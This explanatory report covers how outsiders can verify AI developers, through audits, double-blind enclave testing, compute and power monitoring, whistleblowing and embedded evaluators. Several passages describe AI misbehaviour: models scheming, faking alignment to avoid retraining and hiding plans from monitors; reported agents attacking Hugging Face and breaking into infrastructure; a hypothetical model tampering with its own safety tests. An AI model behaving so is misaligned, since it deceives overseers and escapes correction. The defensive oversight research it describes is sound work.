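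An internal court could settle what a release rule means before the next model arrives. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose such a court for the documents that set out how models should behave, not for release decisions. Five to seven full-time staff would hear hard cases, invite public comments and publish reasoned rulings that guide later cases. Darmon and Reed want the court to avoid the limitations of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The Board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, its rulings applied only to nearly identical posts, and Meta could reject its broader recommendations.

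If such a court also interpreted safety frameworks, it could rule on what "significant help" means, and the company would have to apply that meaning to its next model. The court would probably build precedent slowly, because there are far fewer major releases than conversations with users. Lawyers can also nearly always find some difference between a new model and an old one.

Darmon and Reed would put the court inside the company, partly because its rulings would be used to train the model. That reason doesn't apply to releases, so outsiders could sit on a release court if they had the technical knowledge and access. They leave open who should choose the members, which matters a lot if the chief executive is dishonest. He could appoint friends or keep difficult questions from reaching the court. Letting any employee bring a case would make the latter harder. He could still ask the board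 to amend the framework after a ruling he disliked, but he would have to do it publicly.

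## What can outsiders verify about a developer that may be deceiving them?

A board or a release court can rule only on the facts it has, and most of those come from the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, separates the task of confirming that a developer's declarations are true from that of finding out whether it is doing anything it hasn't declared. A developer that honestly reports its tests of one model while secretly training another would pass every check on its declarations and still deceive its overseers.

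The methods available today are much better at checking declarations than at finding what a developer has left out.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor can see and how much she must take on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor can detect | What she still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; remote use of several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | The company's statements are true |
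| 2 | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her |
| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
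| 4 | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and standard cryptography holds |

At level 1 the auditor mostly questions the model remotely, though she can also switch off its safety filters. She might conclude that three weeks of testing gave no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. According to Brundage and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR carried out one of the first audits at this level when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

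A level 2 auditor would catch some of the tricks in the invented release. She repeats a sample of the developer's tests, so she would probably notice if it had submitted only its best results. She also compares release checklists with what staff tell her in interviews, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model she tested is the one customers get.

Neither level is much use against a determined liar. Brundage and colleagues think these audits may find honest errors but are less likely to find fraud. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were very unsure of those dates. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 for a level 1 audit and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.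 A frontier developer can easily afford that, so the main obstacles are probably the missing technology and the developer's reluctance to give auditors access to its files.

Even level 3 depends on good faith, since at least one auditor has to be honest. This assumes less than trusting a single firm would, because level 3 uses several auditors, though much depends on who selects and pays them. Level 4 relies on teams that share no suppliers or equipment, and on specialists who try to defeat the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues have in mind the kind of checking that rival states demand in arms control.

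An accurate audit of one model can also mislead people about the company. A developer may have a well-protected product on sale, an unreleased research model, and an internal tool with much wider permissions than the product. If it offers only the product for audit, the auditor can write a favourable report that is true but reveals little about the other two systems. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

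### A test that the developer could not read

If testers send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can read them and may later train on them, perhaps by accident. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. If testers instead ask for a copy of the model, the developer has to hand over the weights, its most valuable secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside tester who has received a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

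In August 2026 Google and several partners announced a way round this, which they had tried on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. The trial used a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The design works as follows:

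1. One party rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. The enclave produces a list of digital fingerprints of the software it is running. The chip signs the list with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. This is called hardware attestation. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects, and sends nothing until they match.
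3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but a checking program has to confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test. It sends the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.

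The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the test's software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or answers and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues published no score for the model, so the public learned that the method could work but not how well Gemini performed.

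The participants, including staff of Google, AVERI and OpenMined, wrote this account themselves, but they are frank about the arrangement's limits. Google's model relied on proprietary components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions, and it knew this when it accepted the arrangement. The uninspected code would have been the obvious place to hide a way of smuggling the questions out.

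Outsiders also could not check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against the user. In this trial the cloud provider was also the company under test, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. None of this suggests that Google cheated, but the trial would not have satisfied someone who already suspected that it had.

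A developer could also put a better-behaved model in the enclave than the one it sells. Secret questions don't prevent this, so the auditor would still need the signature check from level 2. And the test model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say that the main burden is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than computing time.

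Double-blind testing removes one opportunity for bad faith, because a developer that hasn't seen the questions can't coach its model on them. The developer can still choose how to train the model.

### Looking inside the training run

A developer might honestly submit its real model and still give a false impression, because the model has deceived the developer too. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. If the model schemes only when it is unlikely to be caught, and nobody can follow its reasoning, tests on the finished version may find nothing. A version saved partway through training may have hidden its scheming less well. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as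 the final product.

The least intrusive kind of assessment is a test of these saved versions, known as checkpoints. The assessor can give the developer tests to run, or she can prompt the checkpoints herself and follow up on anything odd.

Apollo would also like outsiders to inspect the training data, including the practice tasks and the model's attempts at them. If a checkpoint pretends to share its testers' values to avoid retraining, the assessor would want to know whether it did the same in real training and earned rewards for it, since repeated rewards could make the habit much stronger.

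In a process review, the developer hands over a log of the problems it noticed during training and what it did about them. If staff find the model writing that it plans to trick its testers, for example, they might train it on nicer-looking reasoning. One such repair may be sensible, but twenty may teach the model to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and the final version would then look cleaner than earlier ones. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how many such repairs are too many.

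A dishonest developer could defeat the easier versions of this scheme. If it runs the outsiders' tests itself, it can leave out the checkpoint that behaved worst, and it also writes the log for the process review. Apollo proposes to build trust with small pilots, using an old training run or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. These pilots suit a cooperative developer, but a deceptive one would want to choose which run or pair of checkpoints the assessor sees.

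Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, which makes it hard to know what a good test would look like. Its best practical argument is that outsiders can examine checkpoints while training continues, so their work need not delay the release and the developer has less reason to rush or obstruct it.

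### Ten incidents in ten thousand records

Auditors usually read only a sample of a company's files. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 records of how its models behaved, and 10 of them describe incidents it has concealed from the public. If an auditor reads 300 records chosen at random, she has a 97 per cent chance of missing any given one of the ten, and about a 74 per cent chance (0.97 to the tenth power) of missing them all. Her chance of finding at least one is about 26 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, she would have to read about 2,590 records.

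If the developer never recorded the incidents, the auditor could use more staff or software to read all 10,000 records and still find nothing. A clever developer that wants to deceive her will therefore leave incidents out of the records and let her sample the rest as much as she likes.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the developer left the incidents out of its records. Reading 2,590 records then gives her about a 48 per cent chance of finding an incident, and reading all the rest raises that only to 50 per cent. She would do better to spend the extra time testing whether the records are complete.

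One precaution is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone later deletes or changes an entry, the fingerprints stop matching. But the log can't reveal an incident that nobody entered. To find one, an auditor has to check records the developer does not control, such as customers' complaints or a cloud provider's bills. On 17 July 2026, for example, an auditor would probably have found nothing in OpenAI's own files about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though Hugging Face had already announced it.

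Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's private documents with its public ones, and giving employees a protected way to report omissions. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. That rule makes it harder for a company to use confidentiality as an excuse, but it applies only when the auditor knows what to ask for.

### Accounting for computing power

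Inspectors can check a developer's claims against its use of computing power, because a large training run leaves physical traces. If an inspector knows that a data centre ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, she can calculate that it had 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the developer's declared jobs add up to only 6.2 million, the developer has to explain the other million.

The figures a developer declares may be false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes that inspectors fingerprint and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. They could later ask the developer to show that the jobs it declared match this traffic. The method would not show whether those jobs were allowed, and it does not cover chips in other buildings.

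Electricity use is harder to fake. In most large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the developer's control could detect this pattern. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

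They then tried eight disguises, and only one beat the detector. By making the amount of work vary extremely from step to step, an operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also increased the computing power needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. A selfish developer might decide that cheating isn't worth the extra computing power. But the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

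*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same researchers, reports a less encouraging result about how much hidden computation of any kind could go undetected by a power meter. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. An operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent. With several extra restrictions on the operator, including letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 per cent. Power meters are therefore better for detecting an ordinary large training run than for proving that no other computation is running.

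In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a real chip and taught a program what permitted work looked like. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods when the chip was doing forbidden training, even under five disguises. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the "permitted" pattern, the program can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training without raising false alarms on honest work, so the inspectors have no sign that anything is wrong.

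Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a state could do forbidden research in small secret data centres even if inspectors watched every large one. A company could try something similar by renting chips through another firm, though invoices would record the rental.

Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also expects low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification soon.

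### People who know

An insider can reveal an incident that nobody wrote down. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies as methods that need little or no new technology. They say it is unclear how well whistleblower schemes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

If 20 employees know about a hidden training run, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If only three know, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Large training runs need many engineers, so they are hard to keep secret. But a decision to leave one bad result out of a report may involve only two or three people, and a dishonest leader can choose them for their loyalty.

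A reward can persuade some selfish employees to speak up. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues would pay bounties to whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. But an employee with $5 million in company shares would lose $2.5 million if the scandal halved the share price, so a selfish one would want at least that much, plus something for the career she would be giving up. An employee with a conscience might speak up for much less, provided the law protects her. Good faith among employees therefore makes this kind of verification cheaper, although a large enough bounty could sometimes replace good faith.

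### Two arms treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet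 Union had collapsed.

So tens of thousands of people had kept a secret for well over a decade, or had never been told enough to know there was one. This makes the calculation about 20 employees look optimistic, because it assumes that each employee decides independently. Soviet staff had little chance to speak to outsiders and could expect severe punishment if they were caught doing so.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and sites, and the other sent inspectors to count the missiles and watch their destruction. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years.

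These inspections made it hard to keep banned missiles at a declared site, but a state could still cheat elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty was abolishing. The Soviet Union had supplied them without telling the American negotiators.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Someone who saw only one set of tests could have thought the missile was legal. Russia denied breaking the treaty.

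The INF Treaty worked better in its first two decades than the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of inspections and partly because missiles are harder to hide. A missile is large and needs a specialised factory, while equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Training a frontier model is more like building missiles, since it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A stolen copy of a finished model is more like a pathogen, because it is easy to hide and reproduce.

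Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger commercial and defence secrets and still fail to catch cheats. For AI, double-blind testing is meant to weaken the objection about secrecy by letting inspectors run a test without seeing the developer's secrets.

Cheating brought little punishment under either treaty, even after it was caught. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and Russia agreed in 1992 to open some sites. The visits broke down within a few years, before any outsider had inspected the military laboratories. In the missile case, the United States spent more than five years pressing Russia to comply and then withdrew from the treaty in 2019, which left both countries free to build the missiles. A government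 that catches a domestic developer cheating has better options, such as fining the company or blocking the release.

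## Can auditors be independent of the developer that admits them?

A government can fine a developer for cheating only if someone reports the cheating. The person best placed to report it is often an auditor whom the developer chose, let in and perhaps pays. AI auditing is too new to show how badly this dependence affects audit results, so the best evidence comes from audits of factories in western India.

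### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

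With the regulator's help, these economists divided 473 factories at random into two groups. A control group of 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, they changed the rules for two years:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
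4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (the dust and soot from their chimneys), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an accurate report.

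Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied. This is strong support for people who trust procedures, because the auditors' characters were presumably the same in both groups.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve without the re-checks. The changes also relied on some of the people involved being honest. If the engineers had taken bribes, or the researchers had rigged the draw, the new rules might have worked no better than the old ones. The regulator also wanted accurate reports, and it adopted random assignment statewide in 2015.

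Re-checking an AI auditor's work is harder than re-checking a chimney emissions test, which a second engineer can repeat with the same kind of probe in the same chimney. A second evaluator can rerun a test on the same saved model, but no instrument measures whether the model would sabotage its developer if it got the chance.

### Enron's auditor

A famous firm can still fail as an auditor, even though it has more reputation to lose than a small one. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it audited Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts in hundreds of separate partnerships. Andersen approved the accounts year after year before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

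In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. That was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation. But Enron was the Houston office's most important client, and the partner in charge had built his career on it. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the work.

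Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had collapsed. The firm depended on its reputation, as everyone had supposed, but the people handling Enron had more to gain from keeping the client happy.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors to hire and pay the auditor, instead of the managers whose figures are being audited. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms' work and can fine or bar them. Companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so no single company can cut off its money.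 In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes a similar board for AI audits, with salaries above government levels to attract people who understand the technology.

The board soon had a guardian problem of its own. From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring the board's staff, and improved its files on those audits before the inspectors came. The board's procedures did not catch the leak. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received one of these tips reported it. She is a fairly good example of what Hurwicz called an intervenor. KPMG later paid a $50 million fine.

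### Letting referees compete

Many proposals for AI would give developers even more say in choosing their auditors than American accounting law gives companies. In the leading design, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses several private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against them. These organisations compete for developers' business. The Institute for Law and AI traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it regulatory markets, and to the policy writer Dean Ball. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

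The case for competition is that private verifiers work more closely with the technology than any agency does and would have to keep their standards up to date or lose clients. For example, a verifier that demanded six months of pointless paperwork would soon lose clients to one that ran useful tests in two weeks.

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, so a verifier could also win clients by being lenient. Suppose a strict verifier delays one release in five and a lenient one delays one in fifty. If each delay costs the developer $100 million, choosing the lenient verifier saves it an average of $18 million per release. That is 60 times what Brundage and colleagues think a basic audit costs, so a strict verifier could not win the client back by cutting its price. The government could withdraw the lenient verifier's licence, but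 it would first have to recognise bad technical work, and private verifiers were proposed partly because the government supposedly struggles to do that.

The institute would make developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay the claims, so it has a financial reason to judge the risk correctly. This fixes the incentive for ordinary accidents. But if the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. An insurer would also need access to the developer's systems to set a sensible price.

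AVERI, the institute that helped test Google's model without seeing its weights, tries to stay independent by spreading its funding across donors. Brundage says that these include foundations, investors, and some non-executive current and former employees of AI companies, and that no donor provides a majority. AVERI could therefore lose any one donor and survive. One donor, Fathom, promotes competing verifiers, so AVERI's funding isn't neutral on every question. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI free use of their models.

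METR is a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. METR can afford to refuse compensation because, by its own account, donors committed about $71 million to it in six months of 2026.

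OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but it doesn't remove the influence of future fees. Andersen's fee didn't formally depend on Enron passing the audit either, but the prospect of next year's fee influenced the firm.

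### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research went into OpenAI to study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. They worked on the premises for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the investigation left out earlier episodes during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and would have to establish whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave.

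OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators stated at the front that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take the investigators' word for this, which is better than taking the word of the company under investigation.

OpenAI let the investigators publish their unflattering finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This counts in its favour, although the attack itself was already public knowledge. The limits on time and scope may have protected OpenAI more than any redaction could, because investigators can't report findings about an earlier training run if they never get to examine it.

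METR and Redwood worked under tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary and stop the evaluators from disclosing the redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether, or how heavily, it had been cut.

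### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access".

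The two companies also promised to let evaluators publish freely. Stan reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and that OpenAI said much the same a few days later.

This would have been a big change for OpenAI. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything, and they defined confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. If an assessor discovered that an unreleased model could write a working cyberattack, that discovery would be confidential until OpenAI agreed otherwise. OpenAI did approve a good deal, including METR's report on GPT-5. But METR (2026)'s account of GPT-5.6 Sol that June still needed approval from OpenAI's legal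 team, which might reasonably look for trade secrets, and from its communications team, whose job is to protect the company's image.

### Three dismissals

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators.

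Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

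OpenAI says that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

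There is some evidence for each side. OpenAI had tolerated loud criticism from the three researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A company may also have good reasons not to publish a personnel file, including the privacy of the people concerned. On the other hand, OpenAI has named no document that any of the three disclosed, so outsiders can't check its account. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed it believed the researchers, but their opinion is weak evidence because they hadn't seen the file either.

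The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Suppose an engineer notices that someone deleted an embarrassing test result, and an evaluator asks her how the testing went. She has read that a colleague employed to talk to evaluators lost his job over how he did it. If she can't tell which disclosures broke the rules, her safest answer is a vague one. A written list of permitted topics would help her a lot and also make it harder for a company to use confidentiality as a pretext.

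### The terms at Anthropic

Both companies were negotiating with evaluators by then. On 13 October, Reuters reported that until at least 5 October each had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. As Stan summarises the report, the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI answered that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work.

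The fear of leaks has some basis, even if it can also serve as an excuse. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's talks had apparently progressed by 8 October, and on 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun working inside the company. They have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may otherwise talk to METR as they would to a colleague who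 works on alignment risk.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

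METR is in the highest of three tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. One in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

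SecureBio now has to review Anthropic's work while hoping for a promotion from Anthropic, although it makes sense to test a newcomer before trusting it with secrets. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, also earns money from the company it evaluates. Stan links to an earlier report in The Next Web that says Anthropic announced it was paying Faculty and admitted in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

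### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It chose all four, and each has its own subject:

- Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second test of the monitoring system.
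- Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's terms in the most detail, and they are noticeably stricter than METR's at Anthropic.

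| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team and time | Six people, from 15 October | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about covert misbehaviour |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
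| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside fixed categories | Freely with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Payment | METR takes none for risk assessments | OpenAI's stated policy is to offer payment, which assessors may decline |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
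| Publication | No veto | Two reports; findings from staff discussions need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff write to each other. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet. The company said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

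Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because a four-month contract, a list of approved colleagues and no access to Slack would give even an employee a distorted view of the company. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord and, by Mowshowitz's account, did not mention the September pledge. Four months is also far short of the several years that Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level requires.

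Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is decent evidence of independence, but OpenAI could offer again, and a possible sale at that price matters more to a company's owners than any audit fee. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. If so, it may still be useful, but it shouldn't be counted as an audit.

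### A finding the developer dislikes

If METR were evaluating a model at Anthropic and learned, two weeks before the planned release, that the model had been tampering with its own safety tests, METR could publish that conclusion. Anthropic could remove details in the agreed categories, and METR could tell readers if it thought Anthropic had removed too much. The public might never see the proof, but it would know that METR thought the model was dangerous.

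If Apollo learned the same thing from an engineer at OpenAI, it would have to find independent proof or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This keeps Apollo from publishing gossip, and a disclosed refusal would make readers suspicious. But an engineer who wasn't on the approved list might never speak to Apollo, because OpenAI would hear about it first. SecureBio could not publish the finding without Anthropic's approval.

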